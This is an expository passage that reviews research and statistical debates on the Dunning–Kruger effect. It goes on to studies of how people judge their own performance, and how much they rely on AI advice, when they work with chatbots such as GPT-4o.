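A more basic weakness of the Glejser test is that it could miss a complete lack of insight. People who have no idea how they did may all fall back on the same flattering default, and then their guesses will scatter less than anyone else's. The line would still flatten at the bottom in this case. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* that the test also can't distinguish overestimation from underestimation. A bend in the line is therefore better evidence of a lack of insight.

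Lebuda and colleagues used both checks on two samples, of 425 and 317 people, who thought of creative uses for objects such as a brick or a car tire. Judges rated the ideas, and participants rated themselves before and after the task. The quarter averages showed a Dunning–Kruger effect in every condition, but the two checks did not support it consistently. The better-than-average effect can't explain the quarter averages, because participants rated themselves below the midpoint when comparing themselves with others, averaging between 43 and 46 on a scale from 0 to 100.

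### Taking luck out of the test score

A second test score can remove the part of the pattern that comes from luck on the first test. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, start from three definitions:

score = skill + luck

predicted score = skill + overconfidence

overestimation = predicted score − score = overconfidence − luck

Because luck enters both the score and overestimation, it distorts the slope between them. Let *β* be the true slope of overconfidence on skill, that is, how much overconfidence changes with each extra point of skill. A researcher who regresses overestimation on the score will instead find, on average:

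*β* − (1 + *β*) × (variance of luck ÷ variance of scores)

If skill and overconfidence are unrelated, *β* is 0, but the researcher will still find a slope of −0.5 if luck accounts for half the variation in scores.

The remedy is an *instrument*, here a second score that reflects the same skill but different luck. The researcher divides the covariance of overestimation and the second score by the covariance of the two scores. (Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together.) If luck on the first test is unrelated to the second score, it drops out of both covariances, and the result is *β*. The method also assumes that luck on the second test is unrelated to skill and to overconfidence.

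Feld and colleagues asked economics students in Maastricht to predict their grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, four weeks before an exam. Students whose predictions came within a quarter of a point could enter a draw for a gift voucher. The 67 students with complete data predicted 7.1 on average and got 6.4. An ordinary regression of overestimation on exam grade gave a slope of −0.77. With first-year grades as the instrument, the slope shrank to −0.60, which implies that luck accounted for about 42% of the variation in exam grades. On the corrected line, a student at the 10th percentile of skill still overestimates their grade by about 1.8 points, and one at the 90th underestimates it by about 0.2.

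The most doubtful assumption is that luck in first-year grades did not affect later confidence. Students who got lucky grades may have come to overestimate themselves, which would make the corrected slope too shallow. Feld and colleagues therefore treat −0.60 as a lower bound on the size of the effect. They also point out that the most recent first-year grades were eight months old by the time of the exam.

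The instrument method improves on two earlier corrections. Krueger and Mueller measured skill with one test and overestimation with another, so that the same luck wouldn't affect both. But luck on the test that measures skill then pulls the slope towards zero. Scores on their difficult test correlated at only 0.17 between the two occasions, which may be why they found no effect. In 2008, Joyce Ehrlinger and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, divided the slope of overestimation on score by the test's reliability, which Feld and colleagues say makes the bias larger. If self-estimates rise by 0.3 for each point of score and the test has a reliability of 0.7, Ehrlinger's method gives a slope of −1 instead of the correct −0.57.

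Dunning cites the Maastricht study as proof that the effect survives when researchers stop using the same score to measure both skill and self-estimation error, and his critics agree that it does. McIntosh and colleagues measured skill on 48 reasoning puzzles and self-estimation errors on 90 others. Skill still correlated at −.57 with errors about rank and at −.43 with errors about the score.

McIntosh and Della Sala dispute what this shows, pointing out that removing luck still leaves the regression that comes from imperfect self-knowledge. In Maastricht, students' predictions rose by only 0.4 points for each extra point of skill. Students of every level predicted scores around 7, as they would if they all had the same limited insight. The instrument method shows that unskilled students did overestimate themselves, but it can't show that they had less insight than the others.

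### Models with and without a deficit

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the 1999 grammar and logic studies with much larger samples of about 4,000 people each and asked participants to estimate their total scores. They then compared two versions of a mathematical model, only one of which gives low scorers worse insight.

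The model treats people as amateur statisticians. Each person begins with a belief about their own ability, forms an impression of whether each answer was right, and combines the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The impressions are unreliable. With probability *ε*, a person mistakes a right answer for a wrong one or a wrong answer for a right one. If the chance of answering a question correctly is *p*, the chance of believing that the answer is correct is:

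(1 − *ε*)*p* + *ε*(1 − *p*)

When *ε* is 0, people know exactly which answers were right. When it is 0.5, their impressions are no better than coin flips.

The model produces a mild Dunning–Kruger effect even when *ε* is 0, because a short test is weak evidence of ability. Raising everyone's initial belief shifts the line up and makes the errors lopsided. Raising *ε* flattens the line, because less reliable impressions deserve less weight.

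In one version of the model, *ε* is the same for everyone, which amounts to a noise-plus-bias account. In the other, it falls as scores rise, as the dual-burden account requires. In one of Jansen and colleagues' illustrations, someone who gets every answer wrong misjudges 40% of their answers, and someone with full marks misjudges 10%. The line is then flattest among low scorers, which is the bend Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for.

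The version with the deficit fitted the data better on both tests. Dunning takes this as confirmation that the effect is more than a statistical artifact. McIntosh and Della Sala answer that the fit was only slightly better and the deficit accounted for a small fraction of the pattern, at the extreme ends of the ability range. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their results by quartile, the two versions were indistinguishable.

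These readings are compatible, because researchers with thousands of participants can detect a bend too slight to affect the famous graph. Dunning is right that low scorers seem to judge their answers less well, but this explains little of the overestimation, as his critics say. *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a report on an earlier version of the model, found only weak support for a link between performance and insight in two experiments, which also suggests that the link is weak or hard to detect.

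Jansen and colleagues inferred *ε* from the relationship between actual and estimated totals, so they did not measure insight directly. Researchers have to ask people about each answer separately to measure how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Confidence in individual answers

McIntosh and colleagues did this in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data. In each reasoning puzzle, participants saw a grid of shapes with one piece missing, chose between two candidates for that piece, and rated their confidence from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain").

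To adjust metacognitive sensitivity for performance, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for analyzing how well people tell two things apart. The first, *d′* ("d-prime"), measures performance on the task itself:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Suppose the right answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. The hit rate is how often the person chooses A when A is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often they choose A when B is right. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and *d′* is *z* of the hit rate minus *z* of the false-alarm rate. Someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a *d′* of about 2, and someone who guesses has a *d′* of about 0.

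The other measure, *meta-d′*, expresses metacognitive sensitivity on the same scale. It is the *d′* that a person with perfect insight would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing *meta-d′* by *d′* gives *metacognitive efficiency*, the share of the information behind people's answers that they also use to judge those answers. A person with a *d′* of 2 and a *meta-d′* of 1 has an efficiency of 0.5. A weaker performer who scores 0.5 on both has an efficiency of 1. The weaker performer's confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are right, but it draws on all the information behind those answers.

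Sensitivity rose strongly with performance (correlation .66), but efficiency did not (correlation −.13, confidence interval −.29 to .05). Low scorers were worse at spotting their mistakes because they had less information to judge by, and there was no sign that they were worse at self-assessment itself. This evidence is good but not conclusive. Efficiency is hard to measure when *d′* is close to zero, and the researchers had to exclude six extreme values, all from poor performers. Dividing by *d′* also tends to lower the correlation, which could hide a small deficit in low scorers.

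The low scorers were less confident than the high scorers, but they may still have been too confident. The poorest performers did barely better than chance, yet their average rating was about 2.3, just below the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues reply that the best performers gave about the same rating when they were wrong. They argue that people give ratings of about 2.3 on this scale when they are unsure. That is plausible, but labels such as "very uncertain" don't correspond to probabilities, so these ratings can't show whether anyone was well calibrated.

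The researchers also tested whether poor insight causes the overestimation. They used path analysis, which splits a correlation into routes through other variables. In the full model for errors about rank, the correlation between skill and error was −.54. The route through performance contributed −.69, and the routes through the three confidence measures together contributed +.15. The performance route was bound to be strong because each error was calculated by subtracting performance from the self-estimate. The contribution through the confidence measures is more informative. It should be negative if poor insight caused low scorers to overestimate themselves, but it was slightly positive.

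McIntosh and colleagues add that a model without confidence measures did far better on the Akaike information criterion, a standard index for comparing models. This comparison deserves little weight, because the index is only valid for comparing models of the same data, and the simpler model leaves out several variables.

The same research group found a similar combination of low sensitivity and low confidence outside the laboratory. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false questions on viruses, vaccines and probability, and asked how confident they were in each answer. To keep the number of correct answers from affecting the result, they averaged each person's confidence when right with their confidence when wrong. This average rose with knowledge (a correlation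 of .26). On a scale from 1 to 4, the fitted line ran from 2.0 for the lowest scorer to 2.7 for the highest. People who were more skeptical of official information about Covid knew less on average but were also slightly less confident.

Participants who knew the most gave clearly higher confidence ratings to their right answers than to their wrong ones, while those who knew the least gave low ratings to both. The least knowledgeable participants therefore had poor sensitivity, but they were not overconfident in the way the popular account suggests. The questions did not meet the conditions for calculating *meta-d′*, so we can't tell from this study whether the poor sensitivity reflects anything more than a lack of knowledge.

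The same people can look overconfident or modest depending on how they are asked to rate themselves. McIntosh and colleagues describe a survey in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid and rated their overall knowledge of the disease out of ten. The average rating was close to 7 at every level of knowledge, although the bottom quarter got only about 35% of the questions right. But when the visitors rated their certainty about each answer, the poorest performers were considerably less certain than the best.

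### Training and pass-or-fail tests

Unlike these studies, Kruger and Dunning's fourth study changed how much people knew. After the students had solved the card puzzles and estimated their results, a randomly chosen half received a short lesson in solving such puzzles, and the rest did an unrelated task. The students then looked over their own tests and estimated their results again. Low scorers who had taken the lesson lowered their estimates, which became more accurate.

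Regression to the mean can't explain why the trained low scorers improved more than the untrained ones, because the lesson was assigned at random. The experiment is therefore better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between people who already differ in skill. But it was small, since the bottom quarter of 140 students is about 35 people, and only about half of them got the lesson.

The result shows that a lack of knowledge can keep people from noticing their mistakes, but it does not show how much of the usual overestimation arises this way. A lesson in the right method lets people check their answers and count their errors. It would therefore correct low scorers' estimates whether they had first misjudged their score because of poor insight, general optimism or a guess.

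Dunning argues that other designs avoid regression artifacts altogether. In his example, 95 medical students took a CPR test, and 36 failed. Only three of the 36 recognized their failure before watching a video of their performance, compared with 17 afterwards.

The first figure is alarming for patients, but it is little evidence of differences in insight, because a student who fails can only err by being too optimistic. Three of the 36 students who failed, or 8%, thought they had failed, and Dunning gives no figure for the 59 who passed. If 8% of those, or about five people, also thought they had failed, then the students' beliefs were unrelated to their results, and students at every level of skill had the same lack of insight and the same optimism.

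The video provides better evidence. Fourteen more students recognized their failure after watching it, so they evidently knew enough to judge their performance. The other 19 still did not recognize that they had failed. That fits the dual-burden account, although some of them may have known the correct procedure and judged their mistakes leniently.

Dunning also cites a survey of 1,300 Americans, about a third of whom claimed to know as much about the causes of autism as doctors and scientists. This group endorsed many myths about autism and scored lowest on knowledge of it. McIntosh and Della Sala object that if the knowledge test includes some of the same myths, the researchers have measured one thing twice. That objection applies to the link between endorsing myths and lacking knowledge, but it does not explain why the group with the lowest scores claimed to know as much as experts.

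Both sides accept that people are really overconfident when they consistently apply a wrong rule. Dunning and his colleagues asked people how much £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265. Some people assume the money grows by £5 every year, answer £200, and are quite sure of it, while others have no theory and know that they don't know. Neither noise nor a general tendency to optimism explains the first group's overconfidence. McIntosh and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions, while Dunning thinks they are where the effect is strongest.

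How common they are probably depends on the subject. Some questions are designed to suggest a wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. This puzzle comes from the cognitive reflection test. *Dunning-Kruger Effect: Intuitive Errors Predict Overconfidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2021) links such errors to overconfidence.

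### Whether a difference between groups rules out an artifact

Hartman, Glassman and Hartman (2025), in *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees*, used the same test, giving six such puzzles to 53 autistic and 47 non-autistic adults, nearly all of them employed. On average, the autistic participants overestimated their scores by 0.75 points and the non-autistic participants by 1.85. They argue that a statistical artifact would have produced errors of the same size in both groups, so the difference must be metacognitive.

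The argument fails because the size of the artifact depends on how closely self-estimates follow scores, how spread out they are and how optimistic people are in general, and groups can differ in all three. If two groups have equally poor insight but one is more modest, the modest group's self-estimates will be lower by the same amount at every skill level, so its low scorers will overestimate themselves less and its high scorers will underestimate themselves more.

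Hartman and colleagues found that, among low scorers, the autistic participants judged their own performance more accurately than the others did, but among high scorers they judged it less accurately. The researchers also tested whether the gap between the groups changed with performance and found no sign that it did (*p* = .78). With 100 people in six subgroups, they could have missed a moderate change, but the data provide no evidence that the relationship between skill and insight differed between the groups.

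Part of the difference in average error came from scores rather than self-estimates. The autistic participants guessed about 0.3 points lower than the others and scored about 0.7 points higher, and a higher score reduces overestimation when guesses stay the same. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself. Researchers could conclude that one group has better insight only if its self-estimates followed its scores more closely, or if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than its scores alone would predict.

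### How large the deficit is

Unskilled people are much worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlation between performance and this sensitivity is .66, which is large for psychology. The deficit matters in practice whatever its cause, because people who can't find their mistakes can't correct them. But nearly all of it seems to come from knowing less about the task. Any further weakness in self-assessment was too small for McIntosh and colleagues to detect with about 150 people.

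The part of low scorers' overestimation that comes from worse insight also appears to be small. It was detectable in samples of 4,000 but made no visible difference to the averages for each quarter of scorers. In 2026, McIntosh and colleagues reviewed the studies that tested for a bend in the line and concluded that the biases these studies revealed were negligible in practice and affected only a few extreme cases. McIntosh and colleagues are longstanding critics of the dual-burden account, but the results from Jansen and colleagues, who favor a deficit, suggest an effect of similar size.

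These estimates come mainly from reasoning puzzles, grammar, intelligence tests and general knowledge, where people who don't know the answer often realize they are guessing. The estimates may be too low for subjects such as compound interest, where beginners share a convincing but mistaken rule.

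## How people judge their own results when they work with an AI

The people in those studies worked alone, whereas people who work with a chatbot have to judge a result that is partly the machine's. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people do this with the kind of law school questions that Kruger and Dunning had used. They concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. The paper was published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026 and drew wide attention, but its figures don't support that conclusion.

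### The law school experiments

In the first experiment, 246 people worked on 20 logic problems with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They had to send it at least one prompt per problem and could then answer as they liked. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved. On average, they solved 12.98 and estimated 16.50, about 3.5 too many.

The AI clearly helped, since people who took the same test unaided in a study by Jansen and colleagues averaged 9.45. But GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than the people using it. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 145 of the 246 participants described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

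The second experiment added a group without AI and a £0.50 bonus to encourage careful guesses. Participants expected the bonus if their guess came close to their real score, but everyone received it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average guess | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
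| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |

People who used AI and people who didn't overestimated their scores by almost the same amount, so AI did not cause their overconfidence. Confidence in individual answers was better calibrated with AI. Average confidence exceeded the share of correct answers by roughly 18 points in the AI group and 27 points in the other group. The gap was smaller with AI because AI raised accuracy more than confidence.

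Metacognitive sensitivity was equally poor with and without AI. If we pick one of a person's right answers and one of their wrong answers at random, the chance that they were more confident in the right one (counting ties as half) averaged 62% with AI and 61% without it, compared with the 50% that guessing would give.

The two groups may not be fully comparable. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people for each but excluded 43 from the group without AI and only five from the group with AI, mostly for finishing too quickly.

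### Why the researchers concluded that the effect had vanished

Fernandes and colleagues based their conclusion on a statistical model. It gives each person a hidden skill level *θ*, and gives each group a bias *b* and a scaling factor *σ*:

expected score = 20 × Φ(*θ*)

expected self-estimate = 20 × Φ((*θ* + *b*) ÷ *σ*)

The function Φ converts a position on a bell curve into the share of the curve below it. A person with a *θ* of 0 therefore has a 50% chance on each question and an expected score of 10. If *b* is 0 and *σ* is 1, people's self-estimates are right on average at every skill level. A positive *b* raises everyone's self-estimate. A *σ* above 1 pulls self-estimates towards the middle of the scale, which flattens the line relating self-estimate to skill.

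The model gave a *b* of 0.23 and a *σ* of 1.78 for the unaided participants in Jansen and colleagues' data, and a *b* of 0.45 and a *σ* of 1.01 for the AI users in the first experiment. The table shows what these values imply for three people of different skill.

| Expected score | Expected self-estimate without AI | Expected self-estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
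| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

Without AI, the weakest of the three overestimates by 3 points and the strongest underestimates by about 1. With AI, all three overestimate by between 2 and 3.5 points. Fernandes and colleagues had decided that a Dunning–Kruger effect (DKE) requires both a positive *b* and a *σ* above 1. Since *σ* was almost exactly 1 with AI, they reported that the effect was gone. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said "the DKE vanishes" in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT.

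Fernandes and colleagues call *σ* "metacognitive noise", but it measures how flat the line is, not how widely self-estimates scatter among people of the same skill. It has one value for the whole group. A high *σ* with a positive *b* is therefore what the noise-plus-bias account predicts, not evidence that low scorers have worse insight than high scorers.

People can judge themselves poorly even when the model gives a *σ* of 1. In the first experiment, self-estimates correlated with scores at only 0.32 and rose by about 0.4 points for each extra point of score. The model can still give a *σ* of 1 because it infers each person's hidden skill from both the score and the self-estimate. A high self-estimate somewhat raises the model's estimate of that person's skill, which makes the self-estimate look more accurate than it was.

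The second experiment also gave a less clear result than the first. The estimate of *σ* was 1.13 with AI and 1.53 without it, and the ranges of plausible values overlapped (0.93 to 1.36 and 1.18 to 1.96). The researchers calculated about a 90% probability that *σ* was above 1 even with AI. The experiment did not support the claim that AI doubles people's optimism, since *b* was slightly lower with AI (0.63) than without it (0.75).

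### Low scorers still overestimated themselves most

The averages from the first experiment show the Dunning–Kruger effect as it is usually defined. Fernandes and colleagues meant to divide the participants into quarters by score, but so many people had the same score that the four groups were very unequal in size. Everyone in the second group scored 14, everyone in the third 15 and everyone in the top group 16. In the table, the lowest group's average score is calculated from the overall average, and the actual percentiles are calculated from the group sizes.

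| Score with AI | People | Guess of own score | Overestimate | Actual percentile (average) | Percentile they gave themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or less (average 10.8) | 110 | 15.4 | 4.5 | 22 | 65 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 | 3.4 | 57 | 71 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 80 | 72 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.7 | 1.7 | 96 | 71 |

The lowest group overestimated its score by 4.5 points and the top group by 1.7, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (*p* = .006). In percentiles, the lowest group placed itself 43 points too high and the top group 25 points too low, a pattern even closer to the graph from 1999. In the second experiment, the lowest group also overestimated its score more than the top group did, both with and without AI.

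Fernandes and colleagues knew about the difference between the groups but argued that bias alone could produce it. They are right, and bias alone could also produce the usual graph from studies without AI. If a pattern doesn't count as a Dunning–Kruger effect when general optimism and regression to the mean can explain it, then most of the evidence for the effect since 1999 doesn't count either.

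The reported correlation of −0.43 between overestimation and score adds nothing to this. Overestimation is the guess minus the score, so its correlation with score follows arithmetically from the correlation between guesses and scores (0.32) and their standard deviations (3.72 and 2.88). The same calculation reproduces the correlations in the second experiment, −0.42 with AI and −0.54 without it.

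### What a narrow range of scores does

AI weakened the Dunning–Kruger effect, but largely by making people's scores more alike. If everyone copies the chatbot's answers, scores 14 and guesses 17, they all overestimate by three points. The effect disappears because no low scorers are left to overestimate by more, but nobody understands their own performance any better. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility among their limitations, writing that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance".

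The second experiment came part of the way towards this. The standard deviation of the scores was 3.59 without AI and 2.44 with it. On the line that best fits each group's results, a person one standard deviation below the group's average overestimates their score by more than a person one standard deviation above it. The difference is 5.1 points without AI and 2.7 with it. More than half of the drop comes from the narrower spread of scores. The rest comes from a steeper line, since people's guesses of their own scores rose by 0.44 points per point of actual score with AI and by 0.29 without it.

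That steeper line may reflect better insight, but it could also have appeared because following the chatbot more closely led people both to expect better results and to get them.

When scores are bunched this tightly, luck also has more influence on who counts as a low scorer. If someone has a two-in-three chance of solving each of 20 problems, their score will vary by about 2.1 points from test to test by luck alone. If each answer is an independent draw, as the researchers' model assumes, luck would account for roughly three quarters of the variation in AI users' scores in the second experiment, and about two fifths for people without AI. The true share is smaller if GPT-4o reliably solved some problems and reliably failed others. Even so, only one point separates the second and third groups in the table, so one chance error by the chatbot could easily have moved someone between them.

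Fernandes and colleagues grouped the AI users by their scores with AI and did not test the same people without it, which is a more serious problem for studying novices. A trained logician and a complete beginner who both paste in every question will get about the same score and end up in the same group. Someone who copied every answer would typically have scored about 13 or 14, so people who scored far below that had probably overruled the chatbot when it was right, or prompted it badly. The lowest group may therefore include many of the people who trusted the AI least. The results for low scorers don't show how domain novices compare with experts.

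### What users thought the AI could do

Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the test, to guess how many of the 20 problems the AI would solve on its own, which bears more directly on overtrust. The true figure was 13.65.

| Score with AI | Guess of the AI's score, before | Guess of the AI's score, after |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or less | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| 14 | 16.5 | 17.7 |
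| 15 | 18.3 | 18.7 |
| 16 | 16.3 | 18.0 |

Every group thought the AI was better than it was, and low scorers did not rate it more highly than the others. Some of the averages are slightly unreliable. The standard deviation of the guesses is larger than a scale from 0 to 20 allows in the third group both times and in the lowest group after the test, so some people must have entered numbers above 20. If each group had one such entry, it raised the later average by at most 1 point in the lowest group and 1.4 in the third. Without it, both averages would still be well above 13.65, and the lowest group's would still not be the highest.

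A guess above the AI's real score is overtrust by Lee and See's standard, which compares trust with what the system can do. It is harder to say whether the guess was also higher than the users' evidence warranted. Before the test, someone who knew GPT-4o only by reputation could reasonably have guessed 16. But in the groups that scored 14 and 16, the guesses rose by more than a point after the chatbot had helped with 20 problems and probably got about six of them wrong. Users who noticed those mistakes should have lowered their guesses, and users who couldn't check the answers had little reason to raise them.

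These guesses may also explain why people overestimated their own results. On average, participants thought that the AI alone would solve 17.7 problems and that they had solved 16.5 with its help. Someone who expects the AI to do that well and copies most of its answers will guess too high a score for themselves, even if they don't overrate their own ability.

### Output, understanding and self-assessment

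Without tools, the quality of someone's work is a fairly good guide to what they understand, but with AI a beginner can hand in an essay that looks like an expert's. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) therefore proposes tracking a person's output, understanding, self-assessment and calibration separately. Koch argues that it is too simple to say, as many people do, that AI moves people further up the Dunning–Kruger curve by letting them mistake polished work for their own competence.

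In Koch's model, AI pulls these apart in three ways:

- Output improves much more than understanding.
- People raise their assessment of themselves about as much as their output improves.
- Their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

Koch's paper reviews earlier studies and contains no new data. The best support for the first point is a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students. Compared with the control group, students who used a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on later assessments without AI. A tutor designed to protect learning raised practice scores even more and avoided much of the later drop in scores.

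The second point is more doubtful. Koch's model requires people to mistake the AI's contribution for their own ability. The second law school experiment seems to fit the model, since average scores were 3.6 points higher with AI and average guesses were 3.5 points higher. But participants were guessing their results with the AI's help, and those results had improved, so their higher guesses need not mean they made this mistake. In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many problems they could solve without AI. The average answer was 11.64 before they solved 20 problems with ChatGPT and 11.61 afterward, so using it had no effect on how highly they rated their unaided ability.

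The third point fits some of the evidence. Koch illustrates it with a diagram of the first law school experiment, which shows the gap between performance and self-assessment widening. In the second experiment, which had a proper comparison group, the gap stayed the same for total scores, while calibration on individual answers improved.

Koch's distinction between output and understanding is still useful, because a question such as "How well did you do?" can refer to either. Koch also expects novices to be more affected than people with subject expertise or outside feedback, who have another way of judging their competence. The law school experiments can't test this because they didn't measure participants' expertise.

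### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In the law school experiments, people overestimated themselves even without AI. The pattern was very different in five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

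In the first experiment, the AI answered live. In the other four, participants saw one of three answers it had given earlier. The last three experiments also offered some participants money for accuracy. The percentages below are for participants who were not offered money.

| Experiment | People in total | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
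|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The best-known result, a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, comes from experiment 1b alone and is the largest of the five. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports it alongside accuracy and confidence figures from other experiments. "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared in every experiment, even in experiment 4, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

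Participants seem to have copied the AI almost completely. Under the researchers' scoring rules, at most two of the 18 prepared answers (three for each question) were acceptable, so someone who copied every answer could expect to get at most about 11% right. Participants with AI got between 7% and 11% right. People without AI did considerably better, so the AI's answers must have replaced some correct answers that people would have given on their own, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

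Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI and with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 and people answered 28% of the questions correctly, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, but only 10% of the answers were correct. The Dunning–Kruger effect can't explain this overconfidence, because people were not overrating themselves before the AI gave them an answer. These experiments suggest that AI advice can make people confidently wrong even on questions they can tell they lack the knowledge to answer. Kruger and Dunning did not expect their effect in such cases.

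People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of these stakes, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%, and 16% of their answers were correct instead of 11%. They still lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, while people without AI, who declined to answer 41% of the time, lost about 3 cents.

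Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. Participants certainly over-relied on it, but whether they overtrusted it depends on what they could have known. They didn't know which model they were using, or that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. When the researchers gave the same six questions to leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all three got the one about a character's car wrong but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models had good reason to expect a correct answer. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 2, participants with AI and money at stake were about 74% confident, so answering was reasonable given what they believed.

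The researchers did not compare people who knew the films well with people who didn't. They also haven't tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right.

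## Why following an AI more often need not mean trusting it too much

Participants in the film experiments copied almost every wrong answer the AI gave them, but they may have had good reason to believe it. Comparisons between novices and experts can also make reasonable reliance look like too much trust. Researchers usually measure how often each group follows wrong advice, and novices can score higher because they know less about the subject, even if both groups judge the AI's reliability correctly.

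Suppose a novice and an expert answer two-option questions. Without help, the novice gets 60% right and the expert 85%. The AI gets 80% right. All three make their mistakes independently, so the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder than the others for the novice or the expert.

### How researchers measure reliance

A user can follow or reject an AI's advice, and that advice can be correct or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use these outcomes to separate the amount of reliance from its quality. Users become more accurate if they get better at spotting the AI's mistakes or if they simply follow a good AI more often.

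Researchers summarize the outcomes in several ways. The *over-reliance rate* is usually the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user also gives as a final answer. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which users change to the AI's answer, so it requires them to answer once before they see the advice. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report over-reliance, eight the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction.

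For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who values a used car at $10,000, sees an AI estimate of $14,000 and settles on $11,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

### Matching the AI by chance

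The table shows how often the novice and the expert would agree with the AI if neither of them looked at its answers.

| Out of 100 questions | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI, both right | 48 | 68 |
| Same answer as the AI, both wrong | 8 | 3 |
| Different answers, AI right | 32 | 12 |
| Different answers, AI wrong | 12 | 17 |

The AI gets 20 questions wrong. The novice gives the same wrong answer as the AI on eight of them (40%) and the expert on three (15%). A researcher who saw only the final answers would report that the novice over-relied on the AI far more than the expert, although neither relied on it at all. If the researcher used the agreement fraction instead, the expert would appear to rely on the AI more, because the expert agrees with it on 71 questions and the novice on only 56.

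Chance agreement also exaggerates differences between people who use the AI. If the novice and the expert both copy it on a random half of the questions and answer the rest themselves, the novice will give 70% of the AI's wrong answers and the expert 57.5%; the whole gap comes from the questions they answered themselves.

With more options, people are less likely to match a wrong answer by accident. If there were four options and the novice's mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the 40% would fall to about 13%. But people's mistakes are not independent of the AI's, since some questions mislead both. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 two-option decisions, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen the AI's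 answer still gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time.

Despite this problem, ten of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis' review take what they call the traditional view of reliance. On that view, a user who starts with a wrong answer, sees the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it has over-relied. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that such counts mix real reliance with mere overlap between the person's answer and the AI's. They ask for a first answer and leave out the cases in which the AI only confirms it. They then calculate two rates:

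- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI gives the right one.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of correct first answers that people keep when the AI gives a wrong one.

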